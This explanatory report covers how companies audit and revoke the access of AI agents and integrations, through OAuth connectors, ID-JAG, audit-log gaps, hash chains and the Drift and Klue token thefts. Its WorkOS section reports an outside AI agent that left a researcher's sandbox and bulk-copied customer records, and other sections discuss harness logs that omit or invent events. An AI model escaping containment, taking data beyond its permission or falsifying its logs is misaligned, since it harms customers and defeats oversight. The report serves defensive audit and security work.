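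According to Google's *OAuth log events*, Google also logs each grant and revocation, with the user, the application, its client ID, the scopes and usually an IP address. None of the listed fields identifies the user's account at the outside application, so the administrator can establish that John gave Claude access to Gmail at 9:14 but not which Claude account received it. The IP address might suggest that John was at home, but that is weak evidence that he used a personal Claude account, since people also use their work accounts at home.

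Removing the grant may also affect legitimate work. If John has connected both Claude accounts to the same mailbox, Google probably lists them as one application, so removing it would probably disconnect both.

Google's default setting lets employees sign in to any outside application and give it access to their data. An administrator can change this by restricting a service such as Gmail, and Google then revokes the tokens of applications the company has not marked as trusted. This would cut off Claude, so Anthropic advises companies that want its connectors to mark Claude as trusted. But that trust applies to the application as a whole, so it also covers personal Claude accounts, which can use the Google connectors too. Turning the connectors off in Acme's own Claude organisation would not affect John's personal account.

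Proving that a revocation worked is harder. Google's list of applications that have accessed company data can take 48 hours to reflect a granted or revoked token, so Claude may still appear there an hour after its access is revoked. The log is better evidence. It records the revocation and, in some of the more expensive editions, the calls that applications make with their tokens. With those editions, an administrator can look for calls from Claude after the revocation. Finding none supports the claim that access ended, provided the log is complete and Claude would otherwise have been making calls.

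Slack similarly lets administrators approve or refuse each application that uses its MCP server, and it provides audit logs of MCP activity. But they approve Claude as one application, so the approval cannot distinguish Acme's Claude accounts from personal ones.

Bold Security says the organisation "has no way to see it happening". This is true of the personal account but overstates how hidden the connection is. Neither Google's removal button nor Slack's approval process can delete what John has already copied into personal chats. Anthropic stores data retrieved through the Google connectors with the chat, and on a personal account it is up to John to delete it.

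### How MCP authorisation works today

John's connection followed the ordinary MCP procedure, in which each user authorises each service. The client, the application requesting access, first reads two files that the service publishes at standard addresses. The files identify the authorisation server that issues tokens for the service and list the addresses for the client's requests. Then, as usual in OAuth, the user signs in and consents, and the client receives a token.

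Slack ties each tool to particular scopes. It also requires each client to have a fixed, registered identity, so administrators can approve an application and link requests to it. This helps them manage Claude as a whole, but because John's accounts share this identity, administrators cannot use it to tell the accounts apart.

In its announcement of an alternative, the Model Context Protocol project lists several problems with asking each user for consent. New employees must connect services one at a time. Security teams have no central control or audit trail because access depends on what each person agreed to, and companies cannot require people to use a corporate identity. The Agentic AI Foundation adds that people who face constant consent requests start approving them blindly.

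### Approval through the identity provider

The alternative is called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. The company's identity provider decides who may connect to what, and employees no longer see a consent screen for each service. Okta's name for the underlying method is Cross App Access. If Acme used Okta, a connection to Slack would work like this:

1. Acme's administrators allow certain groups of employees to use Slack through Claude. They turn the feature on in Okta, Slack and Claude, and confirm in Slack the address of the Okta service whose assertions Slack should trust.
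2. An employee signs in to Claude through Okta, and Claude receives proof of the sign-in.
3. Claude uses this proof to ask Okta for access to Slack. Okta checks the employee's groups, role and any other conditions. If the policy allows the connection, Okta issues an assertion, a signed statement that identifies the employee, the client and the service it is meant for.
4. Claude sends the assertion to Slack's authorisation server. WorkOS, a vendor of sign-in software, describes this as a single request in the background, with no browser redirect.
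5. Slack's server checks the signature, the issuer, the intended recipient and the expiry time. If everything is in order, it issues an access token.
6. Claude presents the access token when it reads a channel.

The assertion is called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. Claude must exchange it for a token before opening a Slack channel, so the service keeps some control. Atlassian, for example, validates the assertion and then issues its own token with its own scopes.

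This procedure would prevent John's mistake. A personal Claude account does not sign in through Acme's Okta, so it cannot obtain the assertion. Acme should still check whether the old consent screen remains available once the new procedure is on. If it does, John can use it to connect the personal account, so Acme also needs Anthropic's domain setting.

The MCP project now classes the extension as stable, a status it has had since 18 June 2026, according to gentic.news. The extension depends on the ID-JAG, which was still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, when the Agentic AI Foundation described it in July. Companies can already use the extension, but the underlying standard could change.

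More products now support the feature, but support is still limited. Anthropic launched it as a beta for its Team and Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*. Asana, Canva, Figma and Linear were among the services that supported it from the start. WorkOS reported its general release in August, with Slack, Notion and Datadog among the services added. Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, also works as a client. But Slack lists Okta as the only identity provider that supports the feature in Claude, and the search company Exa listed the same restriction for its own service in September, so a company that signs its employees in through Entra would have to wait. Slack also requires its Enterprise+ plan.

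### What central approval can reveal and revoke

With the new procedure, an administrator can see in one place which employees may connect to which services, and has one audit trail for all connectors that use the procedure. When someone moves from support to finance, changing their group can remove one set of connections and add another. The database company Supabase makes the same case for its own service. According to Kilic and gregnr (2026), administrators can now grant, restrict and revoke access through Claude for the whole organisation.

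Revocation still has a delay. Exa promises that when a company removes someone from Okta, that person's managed access "stops with it". Anthropic more carefully says that existing sessions end when the connector's access token expires or is revoked. Okta will refuse to issue a new assertion after the removal, but as with Entra, a token already issued may keep working until it expires. The connected service and the identity provider control token lifetimes, so the delay can vary by service. An administrator who needs proof should get each service's token lifetime and its log of calls made after the removal.

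Like Entra's sign-in log, Okta's record covers the connection and not what Claude did with it, so Acme needs Slack's audit logs as well.

Stolen sessions are still a danger with managed connections, and a thief may be able to reach more, since Claude automatically connects every service the administrator has authorised for that employee. Under the old procedure, an employee who had no use for the Figma connector would probably not have connected it. Administrators can limit this exposure by authorising only the services each group needs.

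The largest gap is data shared outside the arrangement. The Model Context Protocol group that coordinates adoption notes that the exchange is useful only if the identity provider, the client and the service's authorisation server all work together. If Acme's ticketing system does not support it, employees will have to connect that system the old way, and Okta will have no record of the grant. Okta will also have no record if John downloads a customer list and uploads it to a personal account, because that requires no connector.

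## Copilot in 2025 and WorkOS in 2026: incomplete records of access

An administrator who wants to know what an agent read usually has to rely on the audit log of the service the agent used. In July 2025 a security researcher found that Microsoft's audit log could omit the name of a file that its AI assistant, Copilot, had just summarised. In October 2026 another researcher's AI agent copied customer records from WorkOS, a vendor of sign-in software. WorkOS noticed only after the copying had ended, and learned whose agent was responsible because the researcher came forward.

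### A missing file name in Copilot's log

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using files and messages those employees are allowed to open. When it summarises a file, the company's audit log should show that Copilot used that file on the employee's behalf. Microsoft says this logging is automatic for any company that has auditing turned on.

Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, noticed on 4 July 2025 that the log sometimes did not list the file. He found the problem by accident while testing a product feature that depended on the log. He explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that the omission could happen by chance, but that an employee could also cause it on purpose.

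Accounts differ on how much was missing. Korman describes the log as empty, and Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* (2025) reports that Copilot created no entry. But Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an entry that lacked the file's name, and heise online's *AI assistant* (2025) refers to an empty entry. The log most likely still showed that an employee had used Copilot and when, but not what Copilot had read. Anyone searching the log for a particular salary file would not have found Copilot's access to it.

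The permissions still worked, since Copilot could open only what the employee could open. But permissions don't stop an employee from misusing files they are authorised to read. Korman gives the example of someone who collects files before leaving to start a competitor. The company depends on the log to discover this afterwards.

The log's design may have made the omission harder to notice. The log records Copilot's use of a file as a Copilot interaction, not as an ordinary file access by the employee. Korman thinks this is correct, because the employee did not open the file directly. But this apparently left no separate file-access entry to compare with the incomplete one.

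### What Microsoft fixed and what it told customers

Korman reported the problem to Microsoft immediately. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's tracker still showed that staff were trying to reproduce the fault. On 2 August Microsoft told him that the full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish a day later. Office 365 for IT Pros tested the fix and reported on 22 August that the entries listed the files again.

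According to Pistachio, Microsoft did not plan to tell customers about the flaw. It also declined to assign a CVE number, which would have put the flaw in a public catalogue that security teams follow. Microsoft first said that it assigns these numbers when customers have to act, and this fix would reach them automatically. When Korman pointed out that its published policy was different, Microsoft replied that it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical", so the flaw did not qualify. Korman concedes that this second explanation fits the policy, but he disagrees with the policy.

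Customers needed to know that their existing logs might be incomplete, even though Microsoft was right that they had nothing to install. A hospital that had used its log to establish who had read a patient's file, for instance, would have had reason to check again. The fix made new entries complete, but no published account mentions Microsoft restoring the missing names in old ones.

It is also unclear when the omissions began. Heise online reports that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity described the problem at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. Some companies may therefore have had incomplete logs for a year or more.

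Microsoft had a similar problem with Copilot Studio. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a simple test. The researchers made changes to an agent that Microsoft's documentation lists as logged, waited 24 hours and searched the log. Four kinds of change were missing:

- changes to how users sign in to the agent
- changes to the settings that control its conversation log
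- sharing the agent with other employees
- publishing a new version.

Microsoft fixed all four problems by 5 October 2025. In November, Datadog found that changes to sign-in and to conversation logging were again not appearing reliably. In March 2026, Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem, but Datadog was still seeing it.

Any company can run this kind of test by asking an agent to read a harmless file and checking the next day whether the log lists it. It should repeat the test regularly, because a company that tested Copilot Studio only in October would have drawn the wrong conclusion about November.

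### An outside agent in WorkOS's sales tool

WorkOS's sales staff looked up customers in an internal tool that combined data from several systems. On 25 October 2026, an AI agent that had left an outside researcher's test environment gained access to the tool. On 30 October, it retrieved records in bulk. The same day, an employee noticed that one of the connected systems was unusually busy. WorkOS traced the queries to the tool and removed its public access.

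WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) names four gaps in the tool's protection:

- Anyone on the internet could reach its API, the interface through which programs request data.
- The API accepted a predictable credential that developers were supposed to use only on their own machines.
- The API did not limit how quickly a caller could request records.
- Monitoring did not detect the intruder in the five days between the first access and the bulk retrieval.

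WorkOS had already moved most of its internal tools to a newer platform with stronger controls, but not the one involved in the incident. The company concedes that those controls would have prevented the incident or at least reduced the harm.

A register of WorkOS's own agents would not have helped, because this agent belonged to somebody else. The credential probably did little to identify the intruder either, since anyone could have guessed it. The warning depended on an employee noticing the load on a connected system. If the agent had copied the records slowly, the load might not have stood out.

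The agent had access to names, email addresses, phone numbers and job titles of people at customer companies. It could also read account histories, information about customers' use of WorkOS products, and excerpts from sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations. Some of the support messages contained email addresses of the customers' own users. WorkOS found that the incident affected only its sales and support systems, and an independent forensics firm confirmed this. The company has not said how many customers were affected. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) cites a press report that WorkOS has at least 3,000 customers.

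### How WorkOS learned whose agent it was

WorkOS published its first notice on 2 November, before it knew who was responsible. Its *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) reported that the intruder had used an AI-assisted hacking framework. The framework was ARTEX. Bot Mutiny notes that other intruders have used it, including a group linked to China, so the finding did not narrow the search much.

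The researcher then contacted WorkOS, accepted responsibility and, at the company's request, supplied details of the agent's requests, their times and the traces its activity left. WorkOS and the forensics firm compared this evidence with WorkOS's logs and confirmed that it matched. This all happened between 3 and 5 November.

The match is good evidence that the researcher's agent was the intruder, because somebody who had only read the public notice would not have known when the agent made each request or what it asked for. But WorkOS's logs cover only what happened on its own systems, so they cannot confirm the researcher's explanation that the agent contacted WorkOS by accident.

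WorkOS's logs also may not show when the intrusion began. The company describes 25 October as the "first confirmed" unauthorised access, so there may have been earlier access. The researcher's records might help settle this if they are complete, but WorkOS does not say whether they contained requests missing from its own logs.

### Copied data after the tool was closed

On 30 and 31 October WorkOS revoked or replaced the credentials for the connected services and restricted access to all its internally developed tools. These steps protected the data that the agent had not yet taken, but could not affect copies of the data it already had.

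A copied file on somebody else's computer opens without any request to WorkOS, so no server checks whether the access has been revoked.

WorkOS told customers that the researcher had deleted all the data and shared it with nobody. It relied on the researcher's confirmation for both claims. The forensics firm validated the attribution and the range of systems affected, but WorkOS does not say that anybody inspected the researcher's computer. An inspection would have helped, although it could have shown only that no copy remained in the places searched. Agents usually send what they read to an AI model, so if this agent's model ran on another company's servers, that company may also have kept some of the data.

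The researcher volunteered the evidence, which makes the confirmation more believable, but customers still cannot verify it. Some of the data would remain useful to a criminal for years because the contents of a sales call, unlike a password, cannot be changed after a breach. WorkOS warned in its first notice that details of earlier conversations can make a fraudulent request look legitimate.

Revoking access does not recover data that has already been copied, so it is very important to limit how quickly an agent can read records. An intruder who can fetch ten records a second could copy 36,000 in an hour. If the tool allowed only 100 records an hour, copying that many would take 15 days, which would give the company much longer to notice and revoke the access.

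The company also needs a reliable list of what the agent read to warn the right customers. WorkOS had to review the affected records to determine how the incident affected each organisation. If its log had omitted record names, as Copilot's log omitted file names, WorkOS would have had to warn every customer whose data the agent could have reached.

### A useful record of one action

Suppose support-agent-17 reads the record of customer 4471 at 9:14 to answer a complaint. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises compliance guidance on what the log should contain: the agent, the person who authorised it, the data, the operation, the outcome of the policy check and a time that nobody can alter undetected. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) also requires an identifier for the delegation under which the agent acted. With the task and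 the result added, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | support-agent-17 | Which of the twenty support agents acted? |
| Person represented | Employee 208 | For whom did it act? |
| Authorising grant | Grant 5120, read customer records, approved by the head of support | Who allowed this kind of access? |
| Task | Answer complaint 881 | Did the agent have a reason to read this record? |
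| Tool called | Customer lookup, customer = 4471 | What exactly did the agent request? |
| Data read | Customer 4471: address and repair history | Whose data is affected if something goes wrong? |
| Decision | Allowed under policy version 12 | Which rule permitted the call? |
| Result | One record returned | Did the call succeed? |
| Time | 9:14:07 | Was the grant still valid? |

The grant needs its own field because the employee the agent represents may not be the person who approved its access. KuppingerCole's *Delegated Authority, Trust & Accountability* (2026), a conference programme, describes companies where fifty programs share one token and the only record of the approval, if any, is a Slack conversation. The speaker was promoting a technology that addresses this problem, but shared keys cause the same problem at the support desk.

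A log needs the details of each request as well as the tool's name. Zhao (2026) notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a draft internet standard for agents requires logs to include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. A log that meets only these requirements could have the same entry, apart from the time, for an email to a customer and an email to a journalist.

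The policy version matters because permissions change. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, recommends keeping evidence of the permissions in force when the agent acted, since a policy document can't prove what the agent could do that day. Goli also recommends recording where the agent got the information that influenced its decision. If the complaint contained hidden instructions to look up customer 4471, an investigator would need to find that complaint.

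To track what data the agent read, it is usually enough to log which record and fields it opened. Copying the data itself, such as a customer's address, into the log would create another store of personal data to protect.

Records need separate fields for the decision and the result because an approved tool call may never happen. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that approves or refuses agents' tool calls and records each decision. In tests that deliberately caused crashes and delays, 4,548 decisions, or 3.6% of the total, reached the agent's software after it had stopped waiting. Another 287 requests never received an answer even though the service had recorded a decision. An auditor who treated every recorded approval as a completed action would therefore have counted some actions that never took place.

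*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* recommends that the agent's software write each log entry when the event happens, rather than reconstruct it after the whole task ends. If support-agent-17 crashes at 9:15, a log written only at the end of the task might contain nothing about customer 4471.

### Records kept by the agent and by the system it used

The agent's software and the customer database can each record the call at 9:14, but with different information. The agent's software has the complaint and the steps that led to the lookup. The database has the query and the data it returned, but probably no information about the complaint. The database's main advantage is that it can record the query even if the agent's software doesn't.

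The harness, the program that runs an agent and calls tools for it, usually also writes the agent's log, and it can leave out a good deal without any tampering. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the log in each. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, accepts a single tool call at a time. When the model asked for several at once, the harness refused and recorded neither the request nor the refusal. This or a similar refusal left gaps in the logs of 19 out of 28 runs.

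Of the 365 unaltered logs in the study, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. The misleading logs looked as orderly as the rest.

Careful reading did not reliably reveal which logs had been altered. The researchers changed one item in each of 115 logs and asked AI models and people to identify the altered copies. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. A Gemini model flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

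A second log made alterations much easier to detect. The researchers recorded the traffic between the harness and the AI model from outside the harness, then compared the two logs. In a test whose rules they had set in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs.

At the support desk, a company could compare the agent's log with the database's log. If the agent's log has 40 lookups for the morning and the database's log has 41 under support-agent-17, the agent's log is missing one, and the database's entry shows which customer it concerned. If the agent's log has the extra lookup, the call may have failed before reaching the database, or the entry may be false. Matching entries is much easier when each call has an identifier that appears in both logs, especially if an agent reads the same record several times.

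The comparison may still not show who acted. In an invented example from Zhao, a company claims that a person approved every external email with an attachment that its agent sent in March. The agent's log contains three such emails, but the mail gateway's log contains four. The agent may have sent the fourth, but a person could have used the same account, so Zhao leaves the question open. If the agent had had a separate account, the gateway's log would have helped show who sent the email.

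Zhao's example also shows that it is easier to disprove a claim about an agent than to prove one. The agent's log records that a user clicked "confirm" for another email, but the log of the server that issues approvals has no approval for it. If the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the company's claim. To prove the claim, the company would have to show that the gateway recorded every email and then match each one to an approval. European law requires automatic logging for high-risk AI systems, but Zhao points out that it does not specify which records would settle a claim like this.

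A company using Copilot apparently had only one record of each file access, written by the assistant's supplier. WorkOS, by contrast, had its own logs and the researcher's evidence, and it could name the person responsible because the two agreed. When an action changes data, a company can also check the data itself.

### What a hash chain can reveal

Somebody who can edit a log may try to cover up what an agent did. A hash chain makes this easier to detect. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find another text with the same one. Each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it:

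`h_i = H(h_{i-1}, entry_i)`

For an example that can be checked by hand, let each entry be the number of the customer whose record the agent read. Let H multiply the previous hash by 7, add the customer number and keep the last three digits. The chain starts at 0. The agent reads customers 4471, 4502 and 4518, and later somebody changes 4502 to 4503 to hide one of the lookups:

| Entry | Original log | Hash | Altered log | Hash |
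|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4471 | 471 | 4471 | 471 |
| 2 | 4502 | 799 | 4503 | 800 |
| 3 | 4518 | 111 | 4518 | 118 |

The second hash is 799, the last three digits of 7 × 471 + 4502 = 7,799. Changing the entry makes it 800, which changes the last hash from 111 to 118. This toy function would be useless in practice, because changing 4502 to 5502 would still give 799. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find such a substitute.

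If the editor changes the entry but leaves the old hashes in place, anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. But an editor who controls the whole log can also recalculate the hashes, which makes the altered chain consistent. The change can then be detected only if someone else, such as an auditor or a customer, has a copy of the original final hash, 111, that the editor cannot change. That copy would also reveal the deletion of the third entry, because the shortened chain ends at 799.

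If the agent also read customer 4533 but its software never recorded the lookup, the log would still contain three entries with the hashes 471, 799 and 111, and the last hash would still match the auditor's copy. The log would be the same as on a morning when the agent read only three records. Zhao proves the general point in the same way. If two different histories produce the same log, no check that uses only the log can distinguish them.

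Dai and colleagues tested this with a real harness. They added a hash chain to its log and made the harness omit a reply from the AI model in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain verified every time, because the log was already false when the harness calculated the hashes.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) grades log protection on a scale from none to append-only, hash-chained and digitally signed. A company should read these grades as measures of how well a log resists later changes, since even a signed log may omit an event. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a log with several layers of cryptographic protection, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

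Crashes can also remove entries from a chain. In Shaw's example, an agent receives permission to refund $450 and issues the refund just before the database loses its last few seconds of data. After the restart, the chain is shorter but still valid. Shaw ran five tests with a database that confirmed entries before saving them permanently. The database lost seven decisions that the agent's software had already received, but every chain still passed verification.

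The service that Shaw studied normally avoids this by saving each decision before it answers. If it can't save the decision, it gives no permission. Across 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, Shaw found no case in which the agent's software received a decision that was missing from the chain. The safeguard took about 45% of the server's time per decision when the system was lightly loaded. Like any gateway, the service covers only the calls that go through it. A company also has to choose whether an agent may proceed when the service gives no answer. By default it may, and the agent's software records locally that the call went ahead without a decision.

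## Salesloft Drift and Klue: cutting off stolen integration tokens

In August 2025, thieves stole OAuth tokens from Salesloft, which sells an AI chat product called Drift, and used them to copy data from its customers' accounts on Salesforce, where companies keep records of their customers, sales and support cases. In June 2026, thieves did the same with tokens stolen from Klue, a business intelligence service. No AI agent misbehaved in either case, but agents depend on the same kind of access. If thieves stole a support agent's tokens from its supplier, three parties could act to cut them off: the supplier, the platform that accepts the tokens and the customer whose data it is.

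### What Drift and Klue could reach

Drift puts a chat window on a company's website. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, used it to let visitors get in touch, and Drift was connected to the Salesforce account where Cloudflare handles support. The connection allowed far more than passing on visitors' messages, so a thief with the stolen credential could list every type of record in the account and export the text of support cases.

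Klue gives sales staff information about competitors and exchanges data on won and lost deals with Salesforce. McCabe and Feminella (2026) explain in *Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft* that the data Klue could access depended on the permissions each customer had set, and could include contact details, deal outcomes and prices. Klue also connected to other services, including Slack, Google Drive and Gong, which records sales calls.

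A customer approves such a connection once. The supplier then stores the tokens for all its customers, so a thief who gets into the supplier's systems may be able to take hundreds of companies' tokens at once.

### The Drift theft of August 2025

The thieves had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where it keeps its code, as early as March 2025. According to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, they later got into Drift's cloud environment and obtained the customers' tokens.

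Google's security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves used the tokens on Salesforce accounts from at least 8 to 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, a figure that includes companies where the attempt failed. When CyberScoop counted, nearly 40 organisations had publicly disclosed that they were affected.

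According to Cloudflare's published timeline, an attacker first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August, then spent several days counting records and checking how many requests Salesforce would allow. On 17 August the attacker ran a bulk export from 11:11:56 to 11:15:18, then deleted the export job. Cloudflare reconstructed the job from other logs.

The thieves mainly wanted more credentials. Larsen and colleagues saw them search the copied data for passwords and cloud access keys, which customers sometimes paste into support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it saw no sign of misuse.

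Nobody revoked anything until three days after Cloudflare's data had gone:

| Date in August 2025 | Who acted | What they cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Salesloft, with Salesforce | Drift's active access and refresh tokens |
| 25 | Cloudflare | Its Drift user account, client ID and secrets |
| 27 | Salesforce | Drift's connection, for every customer |
| 28 | Salesforce | All other Salesloft integrations |
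| 28 | Google | Tokens for Drift Email, and Drift's connection to Google Workspace |

Salesloft published a notice on 20 August, but Cloudflare had no reason to think the notice concerned its own account until Salesforce and Salesloft contacted it on 23 August.

Salesforce disabled Drift a week after the revocation, according to the dates in its *Security Advisories*, which stopped customers from reconnecting it. Revoking tokens ends existing connections, but customers can still approve new ones, and Salesloft was advising them to reconnect with new keys (IT Brew, 2025). Those keys would have been only as safe as the systems from which thieves had just taken the old ones.

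Salesforce had no control over access to Google accounts. On 9 August, a thief used tokens for Drift Email, a separate integration, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this on 28 August and revoked the tokens, so the revocation of 20 August had apparently not covered them. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, received no notification that it was affected, but it investigated and found that one mailbox had been exposed through Drift Email (Elastic, 2025).

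### The Klue theft of June 2026

Klue hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), on 11 June an attacker used a stolen GitHub token to add code to the service that ran Klue's integrations. The code collected customers' access and refresh tokens. CrowdStrike did not find out how the attacker got the GitHub token.

In its 19 June statement, Klue had blamed a "compromised legacy credential" (The Hacker News, 2026). Huntress (2026), a security company that used Klue, understands that Klue created the credential to try out an integration, then abandoned the integration but left the credential active. The credential was probably the same GitHub token.

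McCabe and Feminella, of the security company ReliaQuest, saw the copying run for about 24 hours, including almost a thousand queries in 15 minutes at one company. Salesforce returns at most 2,000 records per request, according to Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026), so those queries could have returned nearly two million records.

Klue's 19 June statement suggests that Klue itself detected the intrusion on 12 June. According to the later summary, Salesforce alerted Klue that day. The later version is easier to believe because it is less flattering to Klue.

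Klue says it replaced the OAuth credentials the same morning. Datadog dates the revocation for all customers to 13 June, so Klue may have cut off Salesforce first and the other services a day later. Klue also sent a general alert on 13 June, but according to Huntress, the alert did not identify the affected customers.

Some of those customers heard from the thieves first. On 16 June, Huntress staff began receiving emails with the subject line "top secret email" and a 48-hour deadline to reply. Recorded Future (2026), another security company, confirmed on 17 June that a stolen token had been used on its Salesforce account. It then revoked its tokens for Klue, although Klue had probably already revoked them.

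Salesforce also disabled Klue's connection for every customer on 17 June. Its *Security Advisory* (2026) says that organisations could not connect through the app "until further notice". The copying had already ended, so the block mainly prevented new connections, as it had with Drift.

At least five cybersecurity firms lost data in the Klue breach: Huntress, Recorded Future, Jamf, Tanium and LastPass. The usual list, given in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026), has ReliaQuest instead of LastPass. Including ReliaQuest seems to be a mistake, because the company states that it does not use Klue and was not affected. The thieves took LastPass customers' contact details and support-case data, but did not reach the passwords stored in its password manager.

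### Who can cut off what

The supplier, the platform and the customer can each end the access, but over different areas:

| Party | What it can cut off | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier (Salesloft, Klue) | The tokens it holds, for all its customers | Data the thieves have already copied |
| Platform (Salesforce, Google) | The integration on its own service, for all customers, including new connections | The same supplier's tokens on other platforms |
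| Customer (Cloudflare, Huntress) | Its own grant | Other customers' grants |

The supplier is usually best placed to act first, because it knows which platforms it connects to and holds the tokens for all of them. But it can't act until it knows about the theft, and Klue apparently learned of it from Salesforce.

When Salesforce disabled all of Salesloft's integrations, companies whose data was never at risk lost them too. Salesloft's status page, *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), gave instructions for importing records from spreadsheets in the meantime. Salesforce later restored the integrations except for Drift, Martin reports in *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks*.

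A customer can act on suspicion alone, but it tends to be the last to learn of a theft. The security company Zscaler revoked its Drift token as soon as Salesforce alerted it, about a week after the theft had ended. Its security chief, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop that the revocation "didn't really matter by that point". Huntress warns that revoking an integration's access may not be enough, and recommends that customers also consider ending all active sessions on the affected services.

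### What each party could prove

Klue could show when the attacker was in its own systems, and CrowdStrike found no evidence of the attacker there after 12 June. But the attacker used the stolen tokens to query customers' accounts directly. If a token still worked on 13 June, its use might have left no trace at Klue, and the evidence would be in Salesforce's logs.

Those logs can show which queries were run, but not always who ran them. Salesforce received valid tokens for an application that its customers had approved, much as Slack does when an employee connects a personal AI account. To tell the thieves' queries from Klue's own, investigators needed the network addresses the thieves had used. Klue supplied four. Huntress searched its Salesforce and Gong logs for those addresses and other signs of the theft, and found that the thieves had taken customer and partner data from Salesforce,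 but only information about Huntress's own employees from Gong.

None of the three could establish everything that happened alone, because Klue had the addresses, the platforms had the queries, and only Huntress could judge what the copied records meant for its customers. The method is better at confirming a theft than ruling one out, since Klue described its list as "non-exhaustive" and a thief could have used an address other than the four listed.

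The logs are also weak evidence that the revocation worked, because Cloudflare saw no activity from the thief after 17 August, three days before Salesloft revoked the tokens. Someone could have obtained better evidence by presenting a revoked token and recording the refusal.

*The Salesloft incident* (2025), by the identity provider Okta, describes attempts to use Okta's stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account. All of them failed because they came from network addresses that Okta had not approved, so they are evidence that this restriction worked, but not that the token had been revoked.

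### The same weakness in an AI tool

In April 2026, attackers got into Vercel, a web hosting company, through Context.ai, an AI tool that one employee used. According to Vercel (2026), the tool's Google Workspace OAuth application was part of a wider compromise that may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations. The attackers took over the employee's work Google account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and read some customers' environment variables, which are settings that often contain passwords and keys. One supplier again exposed many organisations, but here the attackers went beyond what the integration could read and took over a person's account. Removing Context.ai's OAuth grant at that stage would not have disabled the exposed keys. Vercel warned customers that even deleting their Vercel accounts would not do so, and that they had to replace the keys. It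 also published the application's ID so that administrators elsewhere could check whether it was connected to their own Google accounts.

### Which measures would have limited the harm

Restricting the IP addresses from which a token works has the best evidence behind it. The same campaign targeted Okta and Cloudflare in the same month with stolen Drift tokens, and only Cloudflare lost data. Okta had set Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from Drift's published IP addresses. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, concedes that many companies don't do this because it takes laborious work with every supplier. Some platforms don't offer the option.

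A stronger version binds the token to the client that requested it. Okta recommends a method called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which works roughly like this:

1. The client creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one secret.
2. When it requests a token, it signs the request with the private key. The issuer ties the token to the matching public key.
3. With each call, the client sends the token and a freshly signed proof that covers the time and the address it is calling.
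4. The platform checks the proof against the public key and refuses the call if they don't match.

A thief who has only the token cannot produce the proof. The refresh token needs similar protection, or the thief could use it to get a new access token tied to the thief's own key. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) also mentions mutual TLS, in which the client and the server identify themselves to each other with certificates.

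Bradbury argues that DPoP could have prevented the central problem in the Drift theft. Okta sells products that support it, but the argument seems right as long as the thieves did not also get the private keys. Klue is a harder case, because the attacker was running code inside the integration service. That code might have copied the keys too, or it might have sent its queries from Klue's own servers, where they would have passed both the address check and the key check. Binding the tokens would still have helped if the keys had been stored in hardware that does not release them. The attacker would then have had to keep working through Klue's servers, and Klue could have ended the theft by shutting those servers down.

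Removing unused credentials takes less work, and it might have prevented the Klue theft if Huntress is right about the abandoned prototype. It would also have protected Zscaler, which had stopped using Drift in July 2025 but planned to keep the token until the end of August to make sure that nothing still depended on it. The thieves used it before then. Secureworks, another security company, had removed Drift and all its integrations in April, according to Sophos' *Advisory* (2025), so it had no live connection for the thieves to use.

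Narrower scopes would have reduced what the thieves could take. Sophos used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce. Cloudflare might have managed with a connection that could create support cases but not read old ones, which would have protected the 104 tokens. Narrower scopes would have helped Klue's customers less, because the product needs some sales data to work. They might have kept the thieves out of LastPass's support cases, but probably not out of its sales records.

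Shorter token lifetimes would have helped least. The thieves had refresh tokens, and Datadog found that in some accounts they used these to keep their access. Even without a refresh token, a thief with a five-minute access token could have completed the export of Cloudflare's data, which took 3 minutes and 22 seconds.

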